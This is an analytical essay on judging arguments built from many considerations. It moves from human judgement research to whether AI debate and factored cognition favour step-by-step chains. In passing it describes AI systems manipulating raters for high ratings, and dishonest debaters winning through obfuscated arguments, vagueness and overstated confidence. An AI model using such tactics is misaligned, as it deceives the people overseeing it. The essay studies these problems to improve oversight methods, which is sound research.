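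In a 1994 paper, *Judgmental Decomposition*, Donald MacGregor and Armstrong examined when splitting an estimate into parts makes it more accurate. They reanalysed two earlier studies and found that splitting improved accuracy on nine problems where the answer was very large and people were very unsure of it, but did not help on six others. They then collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people on ten new problems. Splitting again helped with extreme, uncertain quantities, but often made estimates of more familiar quantities worse.

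Suppose someone estimates a quantity by guessing three parts and multiplying them. If each guess is typically off by a factor of 2 and the errors are unrelated, some of the errors cancel, so the product is typically off by a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3. That is much better than a direct guess off by a factor of 10, but worse than one off by a factor of 2. If all three guesses are too high by a factor of 2, nothing cancels and the product is 8 times too high.

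Splitting therefore helps when people know the parts much better than the whole. The number of households in a country is easy to look up, and cat owners know roughly how much their cats eat. But one part of the argument for funding space colonization is the value of all future life in space, which is no easier to guess than the value of the donation. The experiments also gave people a correct way to split the problem. Outside the laboratory, people have to find one themselves and may leave out a part.

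### When one good reason is enough

Dawes mentions a study in which 43 bank loan officers tried to pick out, from 60 firms, the 30 that went bankrupt within three years. The officers used five financial ratios and were right about 74% of the time. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, and only 9 of the officers did better.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues turned this kind of result into a general rule called "take the best". Someone who wants to know which of two cities is larger starts with the most reliable clue, such as whether either is the national capital. If that clue favours one city, they choose that city and ignore the remaining clues. Otherwise they move on to the next most reliable clue, such as whether either city has a team in the top football league.

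In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested the rule on 20 data sets, on subjects from house prices to school drop-out rates. They fitted each method to half the cases in a data set and then used it to predict the other half.

| Method | Correct on cases it learned from | Correct on new cases | Average clues used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best | 75% | 71% | 2.4 |
| Equal weights | 73% | 69% | 7.7 |
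| Fitted weights | 77% | 68% | 7.7 |

Fitted weights were the most accurate on the cases used to fit them but did worse on new ones, because some of the patterns they were fitted to were accidental. Take the best was slightly more accurate on the new cases and used less than a third as many clues. Relying on one clue can work this well when that clue is much more reliable than the others, or when the others mostly repeat the same information.

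This result is a real problem for the view that more considerations must give a better answer. It is weaker evidence for trusting one's single best argument, because anyone using the rule must first learn from known cases which clue is most reliable. A donor choosing between causes has no such cases, and two donors may disagree about which argument is strongest. The equal-weight rule scored only two percentage points lower, and using it requires knowing only which way each clue points.

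### What happens when people write down their reasons

Before a rule can weigh a person's reasons, someone has to put them into words, and this can change the judgement. In the 1991 paper *Thinking Too Much*, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts at the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked. Students who simply rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55, but the average was only 0.11 among students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam.

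Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people write down the reasons that are easy to think of and express, then adjust their opinion to fit them. Someone may mention that a jam is lumpy because lumpiness is easy to describe, even if it hardly affected their enjoyment. On this view, a written list leaves out much of what made the original judgement good. But the experts' ranking is a doubtful measure of success, since a student who disagrees with it about jam isn't necessarily wrong.

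Judy McMackin and Paul Slovic repeated the test in 2000 with two kinds of task. Giving reasons again made people worse at judging how appealing advertisements were, but it made them better at estimating uncertain facts. Giving reasons therefore seems to do most harm where people judge well without knowing how, as in matters of taste, and to help where they have facts to work from.

None of this shows that people should stop deliberating about complicated choices. In 2015, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested other psychologists' claim that people choose better between options with many features if they are distracted from thinking about the choice. They found no benefit from distraction among 399 participants. They also reviewed earlier studies and concluded that the positive results came mainly from small samples.

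### Adding and averaging

People also judge lists of reasons that someone else has put together, and they might add up the strengths of the reasons or average them. Adding makes a case more convincing with each reason in its favour, however weak, while averaging means that a weak reason can make a strong case less convincing. For example, if a strong argument is worth 4 points and three weak ones are worth 1 point each, adding gives 7 points and averaging gives 1.75, which is less than the 4 points for the strong argument alone.

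For independent and fairly chosen evidence, adding the logarithms of the likelihood ratios is correct, so even a weak reason should help a little.

*The paradox of argument strength* (Obermaier and Koch, 2024) reports four experiments that tested which of these things people do. Participants read a short article, interview or post that supported a proposal with one strong argument, several weaker ones, or both. They then rated the proposal from 1 to 5.

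| Proposal | Participants | Strong argument alone | Strong argument plus weaker ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renovating a cultural centre | 153 | 3.88 | 4.22 |
| Rebuilding a railway line | 172 | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| Renovating a swimming pool | 118 | 4.32 | 4.04 |
| Annual health check, clearly weak additions | 123 (both health-check rows) | 3.56 | 3.11 |
| Annual health check, moderate additions | | 3.56 | 4.07 |

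For the railway, the strong argument was that passengers would save 30 minutes. Support fell when the politician also mentioned a less curvy route, a quieter ride and less vibration. For the cultural centre, adding "weak" arguments raised support. Obermaier and Koch suspected that these arguments, such as replacing broken tiles, had seemed nearly as strong as the main one. They tested this idea with the health check, where the strong argument was that the check can detect heart disease early. Adding the offer of a free video about cholesterol reduced support, while adding reasons of moderate strength, such as finding sources of emotional stress, increased it.

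The health-check experiment is the most informative because it produced both patterns with one proposal and the researchers had predicted them. But each group had only 36 to 45 people, mostly students. The swimming-pool result has another possible explanation. The article presented the arguments as parts of the building plan, so people who read the weak ones were judging a plan that also included removing scratches from tiles and adding changing cubicles. They might reasonably have thought that plan less necessary.

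In all four experiments, the weak arguments came first, and participants had little reason to care about the proposals. Obermaier and Koch say a different order or a more important subject might change the results. They measured only how much people liked a proposal, so the experiments do not show whether averaging led anyone to a worse decision.

### When more arguments persuade more

Older studies often found that longer lists of arguments are more persuasive. *15 reasons you should read this article!* (Catapano, 2023) describes one in which participants imagined they were jurors and read one, four or seven arguments from each side. They thought the defendant was guiltier when the prosecution gave more arguments, and less guilty when the defence did.

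In another study, students read either three or nine arguments for a new campus policy. When the policy would not affect them, nine arguments persuaded them more than three, even if the arguments were weak. When it would affect them, they read more carefully, and nine arguments persuaded them more than three if the arguments were strong but less if they were weak. This partly conflicts with the results of Obermaier and Koch, whose participants had little at stake and were still put off by weak arguments. The results may differ partly because the campus study compared short and long lists of similar quality, so adding arguments did not lower a list's average, whereas Obermaier and Koch added weak arguments to a strong one.

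Catapano's own experiments, with Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala, suggest that a long list also changes what people think of its author. In the first, 369 people saw a social media post that gave either three or nine reasons to try a brand of coffee. Those who saw nine thought the writer knew more about coffee but was also more biased. They rated the brand slightly higher but were no more interested in trying it. In the second, 374 people read either one or ten positive reviews of a restaurant, all by the same person, and the ten were no more persuasive than the one.

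A third experiment, with 969 people, varied the number of reviews from one to ten. Participants suspected bias more with two reviews than with one. Most expected a customer to leave only one, so a second looked unusual. People may tolerate long lists more where they expect them, which would help explain why extra arguments worked for lawyers in the imaginary trial.

### When a weak argument should count against a claim

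Averaging the strength of a speaker's arguments can be sensible. The forum discussion *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments* points out that a bad argument is evidence about the person who offers it. Someone who cannot tell that one of their arguments is bad may also have missed a flaw in their best one.

Suppose half of all speakers are careful and half are careless. A careful speaker finds a strong-sounding argument for 50% of true claims and 10% of false ones. A careless speaker finds one for 30% of claims, whether true or false. If a claim starts at even odds, a strong-sounding argument from an unknown speaker raises its probability to 67%. The speaker then adds a weak argument. Careless speakers do this nine times as often as careful ones, and both kinds do it slightly more often when the claim is true (99% against 90% for careless speakers, and 11% against 10%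 for careful ones). The weak argument would support the claim if we knew which kind of speaker gave it, but the probability falls to 56% because the speaker is now much more likely to be careless.

One participant in the discussion suggested different shortcuts for different situations. Adding up the arguments works if they are independent and nobody has filtered them. If they probably overlap in ways that are hard to measure, it may be safer to go by the strongest argument on each side. Averaging is a poor way to judge arguments, but it takes little effort when judging an unfamiliar person who is trying to persuade.

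This defence of averaging does not apply to a list that someone makes for their own use. A donor who writes down nine considerations, including three they know to be minor, learns nothing about their own carelessness from the minor ones. If the whole list still seems less convincing than its best item would alone, the donor has made a mistake by weighing it by feel, which simply adding up the considerations would avoid.

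## How AI debate and factored cognition break up a question

AI debate and factored cognition both address the problem of training AI systems on tasks where it is hard to tell how good an answer is. Training needs some signal of this. The rules of Go provide one by determining who won, and a person can judge whether a photograph is labelled correctly. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks too large for one person to do or even judge, such as designing a transit system or managing the security of a large computer network.

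An AI system would learn very slowly if its trainer waited several years to see how an economic policy turned out before giving feedback. The trainer could instead reward something easy to measure, such as user satisfaction, but then the system might learn to manipulate people into giving high ratings. In *Writeup*, a report on debate research at OpenAI, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare the problem to paying a physicist according to how good the physicist's answers look to a layperson. This arrangement rewards lazy and incorrect answers as long as they sound right.

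### The debate game

An answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice, so Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having a second AI system point it out. The criticism may itself be flawed, so the first system can reply, and the exchange continues until it reaches something a person can judge. The basic game has four steps:

1. Two AI systems see a question, and each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
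2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, for example the system that said the most useful true thing.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so both systems get better at winning.

Irving and colleagues give the example of two systems, Alice and Bob, debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. Alice cannot win by switching to Hawaii, even if it is the best destination. Bali was enough to show that Alaska was not the best, so Alice has to start with the best answer to win.

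A full comparison would cover beaches, weather, flights and the possible replies on each point. Irving and colleagues picture all these arguments as a tree, with every statement branching into the replies it allows. A debate follows only one path through the tree, but that path is evidence about the rest because both debaters chose the statements they thought most likely to win. Similarly, a beginner who cannot evaluate professional Go moves can watch one game, count the score at the end and learn which player is probably stronger.

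The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, since it may be true only for some questions and judges. If it is true, a false answer gives the opponent a chance to refute it and win, so training should favour honest answers. After training, users can take a system's opening answer without running a debate.

### What the PSPACE result proves

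Irving and colleagues support the proposal with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that must run in polynomial time, which means the time it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, the program can answer only questions in the class P. If an AI system gives it a solution to check, such as a completed sudoku grid, it can also answer questions in NP, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find.

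Replies and counter-replies let debate settle more questions. If the number of statements can also grow polynomially with the question's length, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle such a large question. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below 2³⁰ (about a billion) and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. Subtraction gives the number in the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. Her opponent, Bob, picks that half, and Alice has to divide it again. After 30 divisions only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge tests only that number, but Alice can't defend a false total if Bob always picks a half with a wrong count.

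The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob needs to know which half contains the error, and no real system could count the primes in a large enough range to find out. Barnes and Christiano later concluded in *Debate update* that a judge can essentially trust limited debaters only on conclusions they have the computing power to verify. Otherwise, a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument, a long case for a false conclusion in which neither side can locate the faulty step. The theorem also assumes a judge who never makes mistakes. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy, and say that only experiments can show whether debate works with real people and AI systems.

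### Factored cognition and HCH

Factored cognition relies on helpers instead of opponents. *Factored Cognition*, an introduction to the idea by the research organisation Ought, describes a person who has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question about an unfamiliar field of physics. That is probably too little time to learn the field. But the person can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers arrive at once. If each copy can consult another 100, there are 10,100 helpers, and a third level brings the number to more than a million, each of whom sees only a small part of the problem.

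Christiano called the unlimited version of this tree HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person has a machine that answers any question exactly as that person would if they had the same machine. The person therefore consults copies of themselves, who consult further copies, without end. Nobody could build HCH. Christiano proposed it as a precise description of a person's considered judgement, and acknowledged that it has many problems.

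Christiano and colleagues proposed a training method, iterated amplification, that approximates a large tree of this kind:

1. A person splits a question into useful sub-questions.
2. Copies of an AI model answer them.
3. The person uses those answers to answer the original question.
4. The model learns to give the person's final answer directly, and the process starts again.

At first the model's answers are useless, so it can learn only what the person can answer without help. Once it has learned those answers, the person can use it to tackle slightly harder questions, which it then learns to answer too. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

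A model trained on answers produced by splitting up questions does not have to split up questions itself. Christiano and colleagues point out that solving the parts of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. The model may find a completely different way to reach the answers, so it could learn to weigh a cluster of considerations all at once. It would learn to weigh them well only if the people who produced its training answers had combined the pieces correctly.

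### Finding the pieces and checking them

Both methods assume that people can answer hard questions through steps small enough for them to handle. This assumption is called the factored cognition hypothesis, and Rohin Shah distinguishes two versions of it in a comment on Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*.

- **Strong version:** For any question, a person can either answer it correctly or split it into sub-questions and combine the answers correctly.
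- **Weak version:** For any question, there is a tree of sub-questions that supports the correct answer. A person can check the answers at the ends of the branches, and can check every other answer if they have the correct answers below it. They never accept a wrong answer when the answers below it are right.

Iterated amplification needs the strong version, and so does HCH if its answers are used as a standard. Debate needs only the weak version, but the debaters must be capable enough to find the tree.

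Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes shows the difference. If you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add one, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so the result's prime factors are not on the list. Many people who would never have thought of this step can check it. An AI system could supply it in a debate, but in HCH someone in the tree has to think of it. Shah notes that people could make up for this by trying every possible way of splitting a question, if they had enough computing power.

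Checking or combining is the one step that neither method splits up. In iterated amplification, the person reads the sub-answers and decides what they imply. Christiano and colleagues say the standard for a good answer is implicit in this decision, which usually involves values as well as facts. In debate, the judge must decide whether a debater's claims support the answer. Either person could ask for help, such as how much a small medical trial should count against a large one. But they would still have to combine the reply with everything else, just as Achilles could not satisfy the Tortoise by adding another premise.

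### One drug, argued two ways

How difficult this step is depends on the shape of the argument. Suppose the question is whether a new blood-pressure drug lowers mortality, and Alice argues that it does with a chain of nine steps:

1. Patients absorb the drug from the tablet.
2. The drug reaches the arteries in an active form.
3. It blocks the enzyme that its designers were targeting.
4. Blocking the enzyme relaxes the artery walls.
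5. Relaxed arteries lower the patients' blood pressure.
6. Their blood pressure stays low for as long as they take the drug.
7. Lower blood pressure prevents some strokes.
8. Preventing those strokes prevents some deaths.
9. Side effects cause fewer deaths than the drug prevents.

The judge needs no special skill to combine these steps, because the argument fails if any one of them is false. If Bob shows that patients' bodies adapt and their blood pressure returns to its old level within three months, step 6 is false, and the judge can reject the argument after looking closely at only that step.

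Now suppose Alice instead offers nine separate considerations.

| Consideration | Does the drug lower mortality? |
|---|---|
| A small trial found fewer deaths among treated patients | Yes |
| A small trial in another country found the same | Yes |
| Treated patients had lower blood pressure | Yes |
| Treated patients had fewer strokes | Yes |
| Similar drugs lower mortality | Yes |
| Treated animals lived longer | Yes |
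| Hospital records show fewer deaths among patients who took the drug | Yes |
| A trial in older patients found slightly more deaths | No |
| Some treated patients developed kidney damage | No |

If the odds start even, the considerations are independent, and each "yes" doubles the odds while each "no" halves them, the odds in favour are 2⁷ ÷ 2², or 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. Bob now shows that doctors mostly prescribed the drug to healthier patients, so the hospital records are no evidence of whether it works. The odds fall to 16 to 1, or 94%, and six considerations still favour the drug against two. If the judge went with the majority, three of the original seven would have to switch from "yes" to "no" before the answer changed.

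If the judge treated this list like the chain, Bob would win by refuting one minor point. The basic debate game can encourage that mistake. Irving and colleagues say that a debater needs to find a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments, even if there are several, because this lets a short debate represent a large tree. They recognised that the rule works badly when a strong case combines several weak pieces of evidence, so they suggested making debaters say how confident they are in each point. Bob could then attack the hospital records only if Alice had overstated their importance. They wanted experiments before relying on this, since people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

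Bob might also have a good case without refuting any of the nine considerations. Suppose the trial in older patients was much larger than the others, and its result is 100 times as likely if the drug does not lower mortality as if it does. The odds that the drug lowers mortality are then 128 ÷ 200, or 0.64 to 1, which is a probability of 39%. The drug probably does not lower mortality, even though Alice's list is accurate and seven of its nine entries favour the drug.

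Overlap can also weaken Alice's case. If the first trial's lower death rate, the lower blood pressure and the fewer strokes all came from the same patients, the three findings together might only double the odds instead of multiplying them by eight. If the other considerations keep their original strength, the total odds drop from 32:1 to 8:1.

In both cases, the mistake is in the aggregation rule, which combines the answers to sub-questions into an answer to the whole question, so Bob must be able to challenge that rule as well as the entries in the list. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise the evidence while the other challenges any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, as in the prime-counting debate, but they are unsure whether it works in general.

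### Rules for challenging the combination

Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues changed the debate rules in 2019 and 2020 as they found ways for dishonest debaters to win. Under the 2019 rules, each side makes an argument of two to four claims. The opponent can object to a claim or to the argument's overall structure, and the debater who made the argument can concede or contest each objection. The next round is about one contested objection. The debate continues until it reaches a depth limit or no contested objections remain, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

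Alice would have to group nine considerations to fit them into four claims. She could make three groups of three and let the majority in each group decide its verdict. Seven "yes" considerations win under any such grouping, but in a closer case the answer could depend on the grouping. If only four considerations favoured the drug, Alice could put two in one group and two in another. Both groups would favour the drug by two to one, so two of the three groups would support an answer that five of the nine considerations oppose. Bob could object to the argument's structure even though each claim about a group would be correct.

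The 2020 rules make this kind of challenge explicit by adding to every argument the question of which answer is better, given the claims made so far. Barnes and Christiano call this the meta-debate question and introduced it for arguments whose claims are all correct but misleading when taken together. Bob could accept everything in Alice's table and contest only this question. The next round would then be about how much each consideration should count, and Alice might have to make smaller claims about the size of each trial or whether any patients appeared in more than one study.

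Barnes and Christiano also let debaters give probabilities, which requires a different scoring method. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true. An honest debater says 98%, while a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards the debater whose figure turns out closer to the truth, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100.

A proper scoring rule removes this advantage, because debaters get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe. One such rule scores each debater by the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever turns out to be true. Over 100 claims like this one, of which 98 are true, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points on the honest one for each true claim but loses about 5.3 for each false one, and ends up about 8.6 points behind.

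This scoring suits a cluster better than a simple win or loss does. Alice can say the drug is 97% likely to lower mortality, then reduce the figure to 94% after losing the hospital records. But the score requires some way to decide which claims are true. When nobody knows the answer, the judge's assessment has to replace the truth, so the score can be no more reliable than that assessment.

The third change allows for claims that depend on each other. Suppose Bob says that A and B are both true, and that together they prove Alice wrong. Alice is sure that one of them is false but doesn't know which. Giving each a 50% chance of being true could wrongly suggest a 25% chance that both are true. The 2020 rules therefore make answers conditional on earlier ones. Alice can say that A has a 50% chance of being true, and that B has a 0% chance if A is true.

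Conditional answers can also prevent double counting in a cluster. Suppose a trial has a 90% chance of finding fewer strokes if the drug lowers mortality and a 30% chance if it does not. On its own, finding fewer strokes would triple the odds that the drug lowers mortality. But the same trial also found fewer deaths. If the drug does not lower mortality, the treated group was probably healthier by chance, and such a group would often have fewer strokes too. Suppose this raises the 30% to 60% and leaves the 90% unchanged. Once the judge has taken the deaths into account, the finding of fewer strokes multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

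A debater can also avoid criticism by being vague. When Alice says that the drug lowers mortality, Alice could mean deaths in the first year or over ten years, and might switch to whichever meaning is easier to defend. Barnes and colleagues respond with cross-examination, which lets Bob question a copy of Alice saved when the claim was made. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it cannot tailor its answer. In theory, cross-examination extends the class of problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which contains PSPACE, although the proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

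Barnes and colleagues tell judges to assume that at least one debater is completely honest and to look for evidence that the other has lied. They say this can be much easier than weighing the overall strength of each side's arguments. Demski is less comfortable with this approach because the judge must accept claims about very large computations until someone refutes them. Demski would prefer the judge to assess each claim on its merits.

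Looking for lies works well when Alice and Bob dispute a fact, such as whether two of Alice's findings came from the same patients. But they may agree about the patients and still disagree about how much the overlap matters. Irving and colleagues warn that a judge may need to understand how probabilities combine before such an argument can succeed. A judge who does not see why three findings from the same patients are weaker evidence than three from different patients may side with Alice even when both debaters have described the findings accurately.

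## Whether debate and factored cognition favour the chain

A judge who looks for a single false claim will catch a bad chain but may also reject a good cluster. This suggests a general complaint about debate and factored cognition:

1. For some hard questions, the best way to reach an answer is to weigh a cluster of considerations.
2. The right weights often rest on tacit judgement.
3. Debate and factored cognition reward only what people can state and check piece by piece.
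4. Therefore, both methods often misjudge such questions.

Research on human judgement supports premise 1, since adding up several modest signs predicts students' grades and reoffending fairly well. It gives less support to premise 2, because in Dawes's examples simple written weights usually beat experts who weighed the same information by feel. The complaint therefore matters most where an experienced person's weights are better than any rule they could write down.

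Premise 3 combines three possible problems. The format may leave no room for a cluster of considerations. Judges may give a cluster too little weight even when a debater can present one. Or the debater may be able to list the considerations but not explain their weights. New rules might fix the format and training might improve the judge, but neither would help a debater who cannot say why one consideration matters more than another.

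### Fitting a cluster into a debate

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model of debate that tests the complaint about format. In the model, a list of features describes the world, and both debaters know all of them. They take turns revealing one feature at a time. Lying does not help them, because the judge can check each feature. The judge updates correctly on each one but will listen to only a fixed number. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

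When the features are independent evidence for or against a claim, the logarithms of their likelihood ratios add up, so a debate can express a cluster. Each debater should present their strongest evidence, and it doesn't matter who speaks first. Any error equals the total strength of the evidence one side didn't have time to present minus the same total for the other side.

That error can be large. Suppose a claim starts at even odds. Nine considerations favour it, each doubling the odds, and three count against it, each dividing the odds by four. All the evidence together gives odds of 512 to 64, or 8 to 1 in favour.

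| Arguments allowed per side | Judge's final odds | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| 6 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 8 to 1 | 89% |

With three arguments per side, the judge becomes fairly confident of the wrong answer, even though every argument is true and the judge weighs each one correctly. A short debate favours the side whose evidence is concentrated in a few strong points.

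The judge can sometimes tell that a debate has stopped too soon. If the debaters use their strongest points first, each remaining reason for the claim can at most double the odds. A judge who has heard six of twelve known considerations can work out that the other six might turn odds of 1 to 8 into 8 to 1. Kovařík and Carey derive a general bound of this kind.

Chains are harder to defend in their model. Suppose a claim is true only if ten features are all present, and each has an even chance of being present. Someone defending the claim when it is true must reveal all ten. After five, the judge still gives the claim a probability of only 3%, and after nine, 50%. If the debate is too short to reveal all ten, the opponent can win just by talking about something else.

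This disadvantage depends on the rule that debaters can only reveal features. Under the rules Irving and colleagues had in mind, Alice could assert that all ten steps hold and challenge Bob to name a false one. Kovařík and Carey left such high-level claims out of their model, though they thought them critical to debate's success. Alice could shorten a cluster in the same way, by summarising the evidence and letting Bob challenge the summary, but they would still need a way to settle how much each part of the evidence should count.

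A free-form debate displays a cluster best, because the judge reads everything and can consider all nine findings about the blood-pressure drug together, whereas under the 2019 rules the winner of the last round wins the debate. But a free-form debate also makes it easier to hide a flaw in the cluster. Barnes and Christiano introduced the structured rules because dishonest debaters in free-form exchanges avoided precise answers and steered attention away from the weak parts of their arguments.

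### What isolated helpers miss

Factored cognition can also represent cluster thinking, because the person at the top of a tree of helpers can ask nine sub-questions and weigh the replies.

A different worry among critics is that people who each see one piece of a problem cannot notice how it bears on the rest. Suppose one helper studies the drug's side effects and learns that kidney damage occurred only in patients who also took a common painkiller. Another studies the trial in older patients, where deaths rose slightly, and sees that most of these patients took that painkiller. In a meeting, one would probably hear the other's report and make the connection. In the tree, the first replies "some kidney damage", the second replies "slightly more deaths", and both stop work. The person combining the answers counts two separate points against the drug, though both may have the same avoidable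 cause.

That person could ask whether any two findings are connected, but nine findings make 36 pairs, and a connection might involve three findings or a detail that nobody reported. They could also let helpers share notes, but the helpers would then have more to read and be less independent. The problem is less serious for debate, because a debater who has seen all the evidence can point out the connection.

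### Judges who prefer a simple story

A judge may see the whole case and still misjudge it. The experiments in which weak arguments reduced readers' support for a proposal give some reason to expect this, although those readers were not judging debates. Kovařík and Carey's result does not address this problem, because their imaginary judge weighs evidence perfectly and makes mistakes only when the debate is too short.

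In *The limits of AI safety via debate*, Marius Hobbhahn raised the related concern that a dishonest debater could win with a one-sentence false explanation before the judge had learned enough to understand the true one. One of his examples is the idea that autocrats act as they do simply because they are evil. Understanding the true explanation requires knowledge of history, economics and people's incentives.

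Shah replied that the opponent doesn't have to explain the whole alternative, and only needs to show why the simple story fails, then keep finding problems with it. Hobbhahn added this reply to the post and wrote that Shah had mostly persuaded him. He concluded that the main question was whether lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Shah's reply works well when the simple story contains a mistake, but it is less helpful when the story is a good reason outweighed by several smaller ones. Suppose Alice's one argument makes her answer 20 times as likely, and Bob has eight independent points against it, each worth a factor of 2. Together, Bob's points are worth a factor of 256, so the odds are about 13 to 1 against Alice. But her argument has no flaw for Bob to point out, so he has to convince the judge that his eight modest points together outweigh it. A judge who compares only the best argument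 on each side will choose Alice.

### Knowledge learned from examples

The third possible problem, that debaters cannot explain their weights, has the most support from people who have run debates. Barnes and Christiano hypothesise that there are broadly two ways to know something, step-by-step reasoning (as in logic and computation) and learning from data (as when someone recognises a pattern or updates a belief on new evidence). They say debate focuses on checking step-by-step reasoning.

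A dermatologist who has examined thousands of moles may see at once that a particular one is dangerous. Debaters could show that the mole is large, uneven and darker than the others. They would find it harder to show that this combination is alarming on this patient's skin, if the dermatologist knows that only from seeing so many cases.

Debate may still work despite this, because debaters only have to give an argument for their answer that the judge can follow, not describe how they reached it. Barnes and Christiano still think it plausible that such arguments exist for much of what a model knows, though they may be very long. They had hoped that debaters could show that such an argument was trustworthy by breaking down only small parts of it.

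Their experience with human debaters made them less hopeful. They now believe that experts can be justifiably 90% confident in far more claims than they can justify to a layperson in writing in a reasonable time. Experts use concepts that the layperson lacks, and may trust those concepts because of long experience rather than any argument from simpler principles. An honest debater must then either justify relying on those concepts or build the argument without them.

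In debates about physics problems, honest arguments built in this way became long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano describe two that had reached about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written. An error in any one of many claims could undermine the conclusion. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. Even with that certainty, 30 necessary and independent claims would all be true only 74% of the time if each had a 99% chance of being true, and 29% of the time if each had a 96% chance.

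These cases are the best evidence that debate favours chains. The rules allow a cluster, but a debater who cannot explain an intuition may have to replace it with a chain that is weaker than the original judgement. It is uncertain how often this happens. The statement about experts is an impression from running debates rather than a count of cases, and physics problems may suit long derivations better than medical or political questions do.

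Learning from data does not always produce tacit knowledge either. The weights in a statistical formula are learned from past cases, and anyone can read them. So premise 2 holds only for judgements whose weights nobody has managed to write down.

### The objection from intuition

People who doubt factored cognition often point to sudden insight. In a passage that Rafael Harth quotes in *Intuition*, Shah gives the example of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who could apparently solve very hard problems at once. When asked how, Ramanujan would say that he had decided the answer should be a continued fraction, then asked himself which one. Shah says this does not sound very decomposable, and calls such flashes of intuition the hard cases for factored cognition.

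Harth replies that "intuition" is a word people use when they cannot explain a result afterwards, however they reached it, and not a special way of thinking. Nobody can observe how their brain predicts where a ball will land or answers an easy multiplication, yet few people call either intuition. Someone may also feel certain that a mathematical conjecture is true, then find a short proof two minutes later. They will now cite the proof instead of intuition, even though it was not the original reason for their confidence.

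If that is right, someone may still be able to justify a judgement that was reached without conscious steps. For example, other mathematicians can check Ramanujan's formulas however he found them. His case, like Euclid's proof about primes, is therefore a much bigger problem for HCH than for debate.

Harth thought this came closer to undermining factored cognition than to rescuing it. If all thinking relies on hidden steps, even the simplest step in a tree uses an ability that the person doing it cannot break down. People usually develop such abilities through talent and long exposure to similar problems. A helper with 15 minutes has no time for that, and splitting the work among a million helpers does not give any one of them the experience. Experts in every position would bring good abilities at the start, but the tree could not add much to them.

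In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*, Shah gives an example that raises the same difficulty. A group of people who don't know differential geometry must solve the last problem in a textbook on it, and each has only ten minutes, which is too short to read the book. They can pass definitions and theorems to one another, but nobody develops the feel for the subject that a student would get from working through the earlier chapters.

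Premise 3 is still too strong, because both methods let a person combine the answers using judgement that may be tacit. Both methods have much more difficulty when the AI system has learned the judgement from data and the person can neither reproduce nor check it. That is a serious gap if people want AI systems to judge some questions better than humans can.

### What models can report about their weights

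A model might be able to describe weights that its users cannot see. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five respects, including floor area and ceiling height. A random weight from −100 to 100 determined how much the character cared about each. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character without showing the models the weights.

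They then asked the models to make new choices and calculated from those choices the weights the models were using. In separate conversations, they asked the models to state those weights. Finally, they trained the models on correct reports for half the characters, then tested them on the other half and on 100 new characters whose preferences the models had to supply themselves. The table gives the correlations between reported and actual weights.

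| Preferences | Model | Before training on reports | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from examples | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Learned from examples | GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| The model's own | GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| The model's own | GPT-4o-mini | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Versions of the models that had never seen the characters' choices gave reports almost unrelated to the weights, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.01, so the models that had seen them were not just guessing what most people like. The best result Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is a correlation of about 0.80.

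By a rough calculation, someone whose weights had a correlation of 0.54 with the model's would pick the same flat as the model about 68% of the time. At a correlation of 0.74, they would agree about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This assumes that the five differences between the two flats are unrelated and vary equally.

So models can put a useful part of their weighting into words, and training helps. The test was harder than many real cases in one respect, because the models also had to learn whether each character liked high or low ceilings. When everyone knows which way each consideration points, Dawes's results suggest even rough weights work well.

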